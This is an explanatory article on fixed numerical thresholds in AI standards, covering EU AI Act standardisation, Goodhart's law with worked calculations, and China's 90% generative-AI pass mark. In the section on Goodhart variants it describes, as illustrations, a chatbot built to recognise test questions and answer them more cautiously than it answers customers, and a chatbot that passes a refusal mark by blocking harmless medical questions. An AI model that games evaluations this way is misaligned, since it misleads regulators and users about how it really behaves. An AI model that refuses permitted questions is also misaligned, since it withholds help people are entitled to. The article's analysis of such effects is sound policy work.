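# Goodhart effects and obsolescence of fixed numerical thresholds in AI standards

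## How numerical thresholds enter AI standards and how they are revised

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of making, doing or checking something. Some standards for artificial intelligence (AI) contain a numerical threshold, a fixed number that decides whether a system complies or which duties apply to it. For instance, a committee might require that at least 90% of a chatbot's answers to a set of test questions be acceptable. Inspectors can check such a number quickly, and companies know what is required of them. Over time, however, developers start to aim at the number, the test questions can leak into training data, and the systems may change considerably before the committee revises the standard.

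Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, use the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process" that experts develop and a recognised professional body usually approves. They stress that a standard rests on consensus, which is why it takes so long to write.

Most AI standards come from committees of national delegates. The international committee, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up its counterpart, JTC 21, in 2021. National bodies such as Germany's DIN send experts to these committees. They also run consultations on European drafts that are open to everyone, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Standards in support of AI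 Act*. Countries also write their own standards.

### Conformity assessment and legal force

Conformity assessment determines whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, in which an authority checks the assessors. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry for a European report on the subject, has the full list. The assessor may be an outside body or the company itself.

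Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. EU product law gives them force indirectly. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or screen claims for public benefits. One requirement is an "appropriate level of accuracy", for which the Act gives no figure. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the detail. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it reviews each published standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that their systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

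A standard of this kind, written at the Commission's request, is a harmonised standard. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but they must then show that their method is good enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, adds that only harmonised standards spare companies this burden. Companies that follow the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission points to while no standards exist for those models, must still show that their method is good enough.

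A numerical threshold in a harmonised standard would be close to law in practice, even though the standard is formally voluntary. The European Ombudsman has described harmonised standards as "part of EU law" when dealing with a complaint that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of JTC 21. Without such records, an outsider who sees only the final threshold cannot learn why the committee chose it over a higher or lower one.

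### The parts of a numerical requirement

Suppose a standard required a system to classify at least 95% of 2,000 past benefit claims correctly before an agency could use it to screen claims for fraud. This rule has the same six parts as any numerical requirement, and each part can fail even when the other five hold.

- The goal is to catch fraud without accusing honest people. It fails if the drafters left out something important, such as whether a family can get a wrong accusation lifted.
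- The metric, or quantity measured, is the share of claims that the system classifies correctly. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, a system that never flags anybody scores 98% and passes, though it catches no fraud at all.
- The test set is the 2,000 claims. It fails if the developer has trained the system on them, or if they all come from one city and the agency serves a whole country.
- The test procedure covers who runs the test, on which version of the system and how many times. A vendor that may try ten times and report the best run has an easier test than one that gets a single attempt.
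- The number is 95%. It may have been too low from the start: over a million claims it leaves room for 50,000 wrong decisions. Or it may have been demanding in its first year and trivial by its fifth.
- The consequence is that the agency may not use a system that fails. Without a consequence the number is a piece of advice, and with a very heavy one the vendor has every reason to look for a way round the test.

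Early in the life of the AI Act, Shrishak (2023) wrote in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, that accuracy is often misleading and only one performance metric among many. The Commission has since met part of this objection. Its instructions to the standards bodies define "accuracy" as a system's capability to do the task it was designed for, and treat "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, as just one way of measuring that capability.

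The metric is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the rule is about. Abdu and Jacobs give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that made headlines by passing the bar exam, and note that practising law is different from passing the exam. They describe an AI evaluation as the use of specific metrics on specified tasks and datasets. An evaluation becomes a numerical requirement when somebody sets a threshold for the metric and attaches a consequence to it. Companies that design evaluations to measure or advertise progress may not have intended them for this use.

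The 95% in the example is a pass mark, or floor, that a system's score must reach. If the metric counts mistakes, the pass mark is instead the most a system may make. A ceiling is a threshold that developers must either stay below or take on extra duties for exceeding. A company therefore gains from a higher score under a pass mark, but from a lower reading under a ceiling.

A process requirement is a rule about what an organisation must do or document, such as keeping logs or naming a person who can switch the system off. It does not set a required test result. EN 18286, the first standard that CEN and CENELEC completed for the AI Act, sets process requirements for quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as translating legal requirements into practical processes that an assessor can verify. An auditor can confirm that a company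 has a testing procedure and follows it, but this does not establish that the system does well on the tests.

### How common the numbers are

Judging by their titles, most international AI standards contain no pass mark, though a full count would mean reading every document. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, counted 44 published standards from SC 42 and 48 in development in July 2026. For JTC 21, it counted 18 published and 35 in development. The major published standards cover terminology, data quality, the data life cycle, transparency, management systems and the competence of auditors. Few of these subjects lend themselves to a required score. Even the documents on measuring performance and assessing the robustness of neural networks have titles that refer to methods rather than required levels.

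The thresholds that do exist are of a few kinds, and some of them sit in laws or official guidelines and not in standards proper:

- a minimum share of acceptable answers, as in GB/T 45654-2025, China's standard for generative AI;
- maximum error rates for systems that match faces;
- limits on the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which are ceilings;
- a minimum ratio between the pass rates of different groups of job applicants, from US federal guidelines of 1978.

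The last of these is the oldest and shows how long a number can stay in use. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, federal agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests, and employers still operate under them when they use AI hiring tools, which the specifications do not fully fit.

The scarcity has at least two explanations. Tartaro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, argues that technical standards cannot supply technical means of meeting vague and contestable requirements, such as many in the AI Act. On this view, a committee of engineers has no technical grounds for deciding how many wrong accusations are tolerable. Just Security gives another reason: companies with seats in the working groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose. The two explanations are compatible, and it would be difficult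 to tell from a finished standard which one applied.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, although EU law refers to a "level" of accuracy and leaves the details to standards. Accuracy is one of the ten subjects the request covers. The Commission asked for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and that require providers, the companies that put systems on the market, to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their own metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

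This is a process requirement, in which the provider chooses the numerical threshold and the standard governs how. The Commission also left open the possibility of ordinary pass marks. "Where justified", CEN and CENELEC are to establish tools and metrics for measuring accuracy against defined levels in certain kinds of system.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, explains the reasoning behind this arrangement. It says that prescribing accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system might not be possible, and that the main aim should be general requirements ensuring that whatever metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate". More specific standards could then cover particular technologies, and two such projects are under way, on methods for evaluating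 computer vision and natural language processing.

Just Security argues that a regulator is in a weak position when it has only the provider's own number to go by. Without a standard for acceptable false-positive rates, it argues, the provider's internal documents in effect define what the law requires, and courts will probably turn to them when something goes wrong. Its example is the Dutch tax administration, which used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published error limit existed that could have forced an earlier correction. This case supports fixed thresholds, but a limit would have helped those families only if someone had been measuring the error rate and had the power to stop the system.

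Progress on the accuracy standard has been slow. The Commission first made its request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. A new request on 23 June 2025 gave them until 31 August, and they missed that deadline too. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from 2025, put accuracy and robustness in one planned document, on which work began in May of that year. DIN now lists accuracy as a separate document, Part 4 of the same series, with a starting date of 4 August 2026. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". A document with that scope is unlikely to set a numerical accuracy threshold, since no single figure would suit both a tumour detector and a program that ranks job applicants.

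By October 2026 only the quality management standard was finished, and the European Parliament briefing described the rest as still in development. The EU has postponed the duties, partly because the standards were missing. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave final approval to the amending law at the end of June. The rules for most high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

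### How long a revision takes

ISO normally allows a committee 18 to 36 months to take a project to publication. In that time, the experts agree on a draft, national bodies vote and comment on it, the experts work through the comments, and the national bodies usually vote again on the final text. CEN and CENELEC use much the same sequence, with a public enquiry and then a formal vote.

European harmonised standards take longer in practice. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) responds to a complaint that a standard takes eight years on average by citing the European Commission's own evaluation, which put the average at 6.1 years from the Commission's request to the reference in the Official Journal. Drafting took 3.1 years for homegrown standards and 4.4 years for another group. A follow-up paper from CEN and CENELEC put the time between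 publication and the reference in the Official Journal at 1.2 years, with 0.3 years for the two bodies to submit the text and 0.9 years for the Commission to process it. The Commission's share fell to 0.7 years in 2026.

ISO, IEC and the European bodies review each published standard at least every five years, and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. A committee can begin a revision sooner. It can also issue an amendment, which changes only part of the standard. An amendment requires less drafting, but the national bodies still have to vote on it.

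Standards bodies can publish a technical specification when a subject is not yet settled. It needs less agreement than a full standard and is reviewed after three years instead of five, so it seems well suited to thresholds that will quickly go out of date. SC 42 chose this form in 2024 for its guidance on unwanted bias. In EU law, however, only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so meeting a threshold in a technical specification would bring no presumption of conformity.

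Suppose CEN publishes a pass mark and leaves it unchanged until the five-year review. If the revision then takes 3.1 years, the average for homegrown drafting, and listing in the Official Journal takes another 1.2, the new number gains legal force a little over nine years after the old one was published. The old figure would keep its legal effect for most of that time because the Official Journal refers to a dated edition. This is a slow case, not a forecast, but it could happen without anyone being negligent.

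The process can be faster. The quality management draft went out for enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and the Commission announced its Official Journal reference on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The last stages took less than a year, and the whole process took about three years and five months from the original request. Related drafts have moved more slowly. The draft on logging in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) reached enquiry only in May 2026, at least six months later than the quality management draft.

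Part of the speed came from exceptional measures that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted in October 2025. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the key standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. They also decided to skip the formal vote on any draft whose enquiry goes well. The committee then leaves the enquiry comments for the next version, which it is to start work on immediately after publication. The first editions may therefore leave known objections unanswered until the second editions come out.

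The Commission wants to shorten the ordinary process too. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported in October on a plan to cut the average from six years to four, about the time that has passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. The plan would set clearer deadlines and make wider use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

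## Goodhart's law applied to a pass mark

A pass mark that stays in force for years gives developers time to work towards it. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measurement becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, but most people quote it in words he did not write, and the best-known versions make different claims.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

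In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that had become targets. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

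Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a broader claim at about the same time. He presented it in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) and again in a journal (Campbell, 1979). He proposed two "pessimistic laws" about numbers that officials use to make decisions. The more they use an indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell gives the example of police departments under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed, which made the figures less accurate and the courts less just. He describes his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

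The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more people expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

These claims imply different things about a rule that 90% of a chatbot's test answers must be acceptable. If Goodhart was right, test scores will tend to become worse at predicting how chatbots behave in use. Campbell's laws imply that the damage grows as the consequences of failing become more serious, and that developers may neglect safety work the test does not cover. Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions or partial effects, so a single counterexample would refute it. Her example of university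 degrees also raises a separate problem, that a pass mark cannot help a buyer choose between chatbots that all pass, even if they are all excellent.

### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and its goal can break. In their basic model a regulator picks a threshold and permits everything that measures at or above it, which is how a pass mark works. The variants are easiest to see with invented examples:

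- Regressional: a high score reflects luck as well as quality, so systems that pass are on average worse than their scores suggest. A chatbot may reach 90% because the test happened to include few of the topics it handles badly.
- Extremal: the link holds for ordinary scores and fails for extreme ones. Among chatbots that refuse between half and four-fifths of dangerous requests, those that refuse more may well be safer. If the pass mark is 99%, however, the easiest way to pass may be to refuse every question that mentions a medicine, including a parent's question about the right dose for a child.
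- Causal: the proxy and the goal went together for a reason that the rule does not affect. Suppose that careful developers attach warnings to medical answers and also get the doses right. If a committee requires warnings on 90% of medical answers, every developer can add them automatically, and the doses will be no more accurate. An explainer from Lancaster University has a similar example, in which a government restricts the sale of rings in order to slow population growth.
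- Adversarial: somebody with different goals from the regulator's exploits the rule. A vendor that mainly wants to sell its chatbot might program it to recognise the format of the test questions and answer them more cautiously than it answers customers.

The variants often occur together. A pass mark can create the motive for the adversarial variant, because a vendor has no reason to cheat on the test until its sales depend on the result. Manheim and Garrabrant relate this to the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

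### A worked example

The regressional variant is the simplest to calculate. Suppose that a system's score is its quality plus an error. Quality is the percentage of all the questions users might ask that the system would answer acceptably. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as which questions happen to be in the test. Across all systems, quality averages 80 points and the error averages zero. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 points. The normal distribution is an approximation, since real percentages cannot go above 100.

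A system that scores exactly 90 is 10 points above the average. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the gap:

expected quality = 80 + [5² ÷ (5² + 5²)] × (90 − 80) = 85

Only about 8% of the systems that score exactly 90 have a quality of 90 or more. The committee would have to require a score of 100 to get an expected quality of 90. A longer test would be more practical. If it cut the standard deviation of the error to 2.5 points, the fraction in the formula would rise from one half to four fifths, and a score of 90 would indicate an expected quality of 88.

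So far nobody has tried to influence the score. The five-point gap exists on the first day, and a committee that knows the size of the error can allow for it. The situation changes if developers find a way to raise only the error, for example by drilling their systems on the format of the test. The table shows what happens to a pass mark of 90 in four cases, with the quality of every system staying the same.

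| What developers do | Systems that pass | Expected quality at a score of exactly 90 | Average quality of systems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 85 | 86.6 |
| Half of them add 10 points of error | 29% | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| All of them add 10 points of error | 50% | 80 | 82.8 |
| Everyone below 90 adds just enough to pass | 100% | 79.4 | 80 |

If all developers add the same 10 points, the order of the systems does not change, and the committee could in principle undo the damage by raising the pass mark by 10 points. If only half of them add the points, that remedy does not work, because a higher pass mark would exclude nearly all the honest developers. The correlation between score and quality also falls from 0.71 to 0.58. In the last case, a score of exactly 90 is a slightly bad sign, because the systems that needed no help mostly score higher.

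If developers instead added 10 points of quality, more systems would pass and would deserve to. The effect of a pass mark therefore depends largely on whether it is easier to improve the system or only its score.

### Strong, weak and benign forms

The example assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how much depends on this. They treat a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens as selection becomes stricter. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, which describe how quickly extreme values become rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to goals and discrepancies that are not independent, and define these outcomes:

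- No Goodhart effect: the measure stays informative, and the goal rises to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the top scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below its maximum, however high the measure goes.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper instead uses "weak" to mean that the correlation among top scorers falls to about zero, and "strong" to mean that it becomes negative.

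The worked example is a benign case because expected quality rises by half a point with each extra point of score, however high the score. The correlation between score and quality weakens among the highest scorers, but extremely slowly.

Thick tails change this because they change the most likely explanation of a very high score. With a normal error, huge errors are so rare that high quality probably explains a good part of the score. With a power-law error, extreme values are much more common, and the most likely explanation is a single huge error. Suppose that systems that pass get, on average, one and a half times the error they needed, as happens under one such power law. If the pass mark is 90, a system with a quality of 88 needs 2 points and gets 3 on average, so its average passing score is 91. A system with a quality of 80 needs 10 points and gets 15 on average, so its average passing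 score is 95. Among the systems that pass, the worse ones now tend to have higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how strict selection can be before thick-tailed errors in the measure make it counterproductive. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it is unwise to select fewer than the top 49% of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures are rough and do not apply to normally distributed errors. If the errors have a sufficiently thinner tail than the goal, the measure remains excellent even under very strict selection.

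A score out of 100 has no infinite tail, so these theorems apply to pass marks only by analogy. But a leaked answer key can have a similar effect to a thick tail. If 1% of the systems in the worked example are of average quality but have been trained on the answers and score 99, they make up about two thirds of all systems that score 98 or more. The average quality of that top group is then about 84, compared with about 86 for systems that score between 90 and 98.

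Researchers disagree about how common the harmful cases are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found errors consistent with thin tails. It warns that future sources of reward may be different. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Its argument concerns optimising general-purpose AI ever further towards an imperfect objective, whereas a pass mark requires only a certain score. Even so, a committee would find it hard to know whether the errors in its own test have thin tails.

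For a pass mark, it is also doubtful that the error in a score is independent of the system's true quality. The developers of poor systems have the most reason to inflate their scores, so the worst systems may have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error has its thickest tails at low values of the goal, stricter selection can make the outcome worse without limit.

### Why a threshold differs from a contest

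With a pass mark of 90, raising a score from 89 to 90 may give a developer access to a whole market, while raising it from 93 to 94 gains nothing. Developers just below the mark therefore have the strongest reason to raise their scores, and scores should bunch just above it. In the worked example, before any developer responds to the mark, about 2.3% of systems score between 89 and 90 and about 1.9% between 90 and 91. An inspector who found almost none in the lower band and many in the upper one could reasonably suspect that developers had aimed for the mark. Bunching alone would not show whether they had improved their systems or only the scores.

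The government required emergency departments in England to deal with patients within four hours. According to ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found that hospitals gamed this target extensively. Hospitals brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations elsewhere while performance was being measured. They kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure staff could see them in time, and put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

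A developer whose system has already passed with a score of 92 also gains nothing under the rule by gaming the test to reach 97. In a contest for first place, such as a public leaderboard, every extra point may matter for as long as rivals keep improving. A moderate pass mark is therefore less likely than a contest to push systems into the extreme range where the strong form of Goodhart's law appears. A pass mark of 99% loses much of this advantage, and so does any pass mark if companies advertise their exact scores.

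The drawback is that the pressure to improve quality also stops at the pass mark. A developer whose chatbot comfortably passes may move its safety staff to other work, especially if customers see only the word "certified".

### Problems that resemble a Goodhart effect

A pass mark can fail for reasons that have little to do with Goodhart's law. One way to tell is to ask whether the problem would exist even if developers didn't know about the pass mark.

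A chatbot's test score is subject to measurement error. If its true rate of acceptable answers is 90%, its score on 200 randomly chosen questions will typically vary by about 2 points from one test to the next. With 2,000 questions, it will typically vary by about 0.7 points. Using more questions reduces this error but does not stop a developer from training for the test.

A Goodhart effect can occur only if the metric tracked the goal before people acted on it, so a metric that was invalid from the start is a separate problem. Campbell describes a case from Soviet industry, where the total weight of a factory's products had been a useful summary of its output. Once weight became the official goal, factories made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails. When the goal was the number of items, they made the smallest nails.

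Fraud, such as submitting a different system from the one on sale, does depend on the pass mark. Unlike most Goodhart effects, it involves lying or breaking the rules of the test, but the boundary is not always clear. In Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to schoolchildren's gains on a test taught them the answers to questions that would be on it. The contractors argued that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. Campbell reports that most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but that they still disagreed about whether teachers may drill pupils on similar questions from other tests.

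A pass mark can also become obsolete without gaming. Systems may improve until nearly all of them pass a mark that was once demanding, even though each score still means what it used to.

To identify a Goodhart effect, an investigator would need an independent measure of quality, taken before and after the rule came into force. If the test has not changed but systems that score 90 are worse on that measure than systems with the same score used to be, the link between score and quality has weakened. A rise in the pass rate alone could reflect gaming, real improvement or both.

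### Whether every targeted measure fails

Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally. In the worked example, a committee can select systems by their score and still get better ones than average. Campbell named two indicators, the census and the cost-of-living index, that seemed "relatively immune to distortion". The census is the weaker counterexample because politicians had until recently made little use of its data. Campbell gave this as the reason people in Chicago trusted it more than the voting figures, although elections had far more safeguards. But he also listed the cost-of-living index among the statistics that already played a regular part in political decisions, so at least one important measure had apparently remained fairly reliable while in use.

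One likely reason is that statisticians collect the prices, rather than the people who gain or lose from the index. By this reasoning, a pass mark should be less reliable when developers run the test themselves than when an outside body does. How much developers know about the test in advance also matters. *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, an article on England's health service, recommends some uncertainty about targets, comparing this to an unseen exam, where the safest preparation is to study the whole syllabus.

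Goodhart's original evidence does not prove a universal law. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed the monetary relationships anyway. Central banks had also picked the relationships that looked most stable, and some of that stability was probably luck, so the relationships could be expected to weaken even if no one had targeted them. This alone would not explain why the targeted measures did worse than the others, which is what struck Goodhart.

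He also noticed that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may tolerate manipulation to claim success. A ministry that can announce that every chatbot on the market has passed its test has a similar reason not to examine closely how they passed.

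## China's generative AI standard, a pass mark in force

China has had a national pass mark for chatbots and other generative AI since 1 November 2025. At least 90% of the answers sampled from a model must be free of 31 listed risks. Standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets the mark. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the standard into English in May 2026. The standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024.

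GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard with no legal force of its own. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, suggested that the standard might become binding in practice. A company whose chatbot could shape public opinion must file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and include a safety assessment. The standard is meant to support that process.

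### The numbers

A developer needs three banks of test questions. The figures for bank sizes and draws are minimums, and the draws must be random.

| Question bank | Size | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

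The developer runs the test, and the model must reach 90% both when people judge its answers and when software, such as keyword lists and classifiers, does. The developer must also update the question banks at least once a month, which Bit Wise attributes to changing censorship directives.

The limit on refusals prevents a model from passing by declining every question. Such a model would produce almost no risky content and could do very well on the general test, but it would exceed the limit by refusing every question in the third bank. The limit covers only the subjects in that bank, which include Chinese history, culture, geography, gender and health.

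Only the 90% mark is in the main text. The bank sizes, the draws and the two refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text gives no figure for refusals, but requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. A developer with a smaller question bank than the appendix specifies would depart from the reference method but would not clearly break the 90% rule.

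All these figures were already in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document put the pass marks in its main requirements and had the developer run the keyword and classifier checks separately. TC260 rearranged the tests but kept the numbers when it turned the document into a national standard. This took 14 months, much less than a European harmonised standard usually needs. By December 2026 the 90% mark was two years and nine months old.

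### What counts as an acceptable answer

Much of the standard concerns political censorship, which Bit Wise calls its "bottom line". The first of its five groups of risks covers content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations, the rights of other people, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others. The questions a model should refuse need only cover politics and discrimination.

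A high score is therefore no sign that a chatbot is truthful. Assessors would probably count an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests as a failure but accept a polite change of subject. The case is better evidence of how a pass mark works than of safety as most readers outside China would understand it.

The 90% pass mark also applies to a single average over a question bank that the developer puts together. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the developer can choose the subjects of the other 870 in a 2,000-question bank. Suppose a model answers 80% of the political and discrimination questions acceptably, and 98% of the others. Both of the following banks would meet the minimums, but the model would average 90.4% if all 870 questions were on the easier subjects and 82.5% if they were all on politics and discrimination.

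A model can also fail completely on one subject with little effect on its overall score. If 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 were about privacy, a model that got all 20 wrong would lose one percentage point.

### Who runs the tests

Developers write the questions and usually run the tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody had done so. TC260-003 required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment. Signing gives managers some reason to be careful but doesn't make them independent.

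Clause 5.1 of the standard suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it "to optimize the model", and then retest. This is a sensible way to find and fix faults, but it is weaker as a measurement, because the developer may have fixed the model's answers to those questions and little else. Neither the clause nor the test method calls for keeping the questions used for optimisation separate from those used for the 90% test. The monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

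The regulators then run their own tests. According to a guide from Guangzhou's government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the company sends its documents and test accounts to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews the material and tests the model. Some accounts include the company's content filters and others leave them out, so officials can see what the model produces on its own. A company that fails gets feedback, changes its documents or its model, and applies again. If the company passes, the national regulator also reviews the filing, and a company that fails there has to start a new filing.

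These official tests are probably a better check than the developer's own, since the developer presumably hasn't seen the questions. Bit Wise notes that the official tests may or may not resemble those in the standard. A developer can still learn something about the officials' questions from each round of feedback.

Companies that complete the filing process can gain subsidies as well as access to the market. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a Chinese guide to the process by 崔, 范 and colleagues, lists dozens of local subsidies for companies whose models complete it. Beijing's economic development zone and Jiaxing each pay 1 million yuan, and Hangzhou pays up to 500,000. Local governments that want AI companies to succeed have therefore added to the incentive to pass the tests.

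### The chance of passing by retrying

The test method sets no limit on how many samples a developer may draw. Suppose that a model would answer 89% of questions acceptably, one point too few. The developer draws 1,000 questions, and the model passes if at least 900 of its answers are acceptable. On average 890 will be, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11) ≈ 9.9

A score of 900 is only about one standard deviation above the average, so the model passes about one time in six (16.9%). The chance that it passes at least once in ten draws is

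1 − (1 − 0.169)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Passes one draw | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 88% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 89% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 91% | 88% | Over 99% |

The calculation assumes that the model has the same chance of success on every question, the draws are independent, the judges make no mistakes, the developer changes nothing between attempts, and the bank is very large. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions and the model's answers to them are fixed, the results from a sample of half the bank vary less around the true rate. The 89% model's chances then fall to about 9% for one draw and 60% for ten.

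Retrying is less likely to produce a pass when the model must satisfy both human judges and software. If each test uses a separate draw from the large bank, the 89% model passes both about 3% of the time in a single attempt, and about 25% of the time at least once in ten attempts. But if the developer can keep a pass in one test while retrying the other, the chance of passing both within ten draws for each rises to about 71%.

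Luck of this kind also causes the regressional effect, but here a developer can get more chances at it by redrawing the sample. Redrawing can get a model through if its true rate is a point or so below the pass mark. It hardly helps a model with a true rate of 85%, whose developer would have to change the model or the questions. This doesn't mean that developers do redraw their samples, and a company that can optimise its model on the questions may have little need to.

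The committee could remove the chance variation between draws by having developers test the whole question bank, but people would then have to judge twice as many answers. Alternatively, it could raise the pass mark. With ten draws allowed, a mark of 91.5% would limit the 89% model's chance of passing to about 5%, but it would also fail more good models on their first attempt. Even under the present mark, a model with a true rate of 91% fails one draw in eight.

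### Test preparation and higher unofficial marks

Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a brief summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that, like exam tutors, help companies train their chatbots to meet the censorship requirements. The summary calls the test a 2,000-question exam, but 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank, which each developer writes for itself. The agencies are therefore presumably most useful for the regulators' tests.

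This account is second-hand, and it doesn't give the number of agencies or their effect on scores. Coaching would produce a Goodhart effect only if it made a chatbot follow the censorship rules more reliably just on the kinds of question that officials tend to ask, rather than on all questions.

Bit Wise also reports advice from NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase says provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires, so it recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial interest in persuading customers that they need to do more. One of its subsidiaries is also listed among the organisations that drafted the standard, GB/T 45654, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek.

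If NetEase is right, officials have raised the pass mark without revising the standard. This is much quicker than a formal revision and may keep the test demanding as models improve. But the marks officials apply would then be unpublished and could differ between provinces. A foreign observer, or a small company without a consultant, would know only the figures in the standard.

A notice from Shanghai's economic commission, 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), announced a public testing platform in September, mainly to help smaller companies comply. The city's internet regulator guided the project. The platform tests a model automatically, then gives the developer a verdict and suggestions for improvement. Its operators say it is at least 95% accurate in judging a model's violations.

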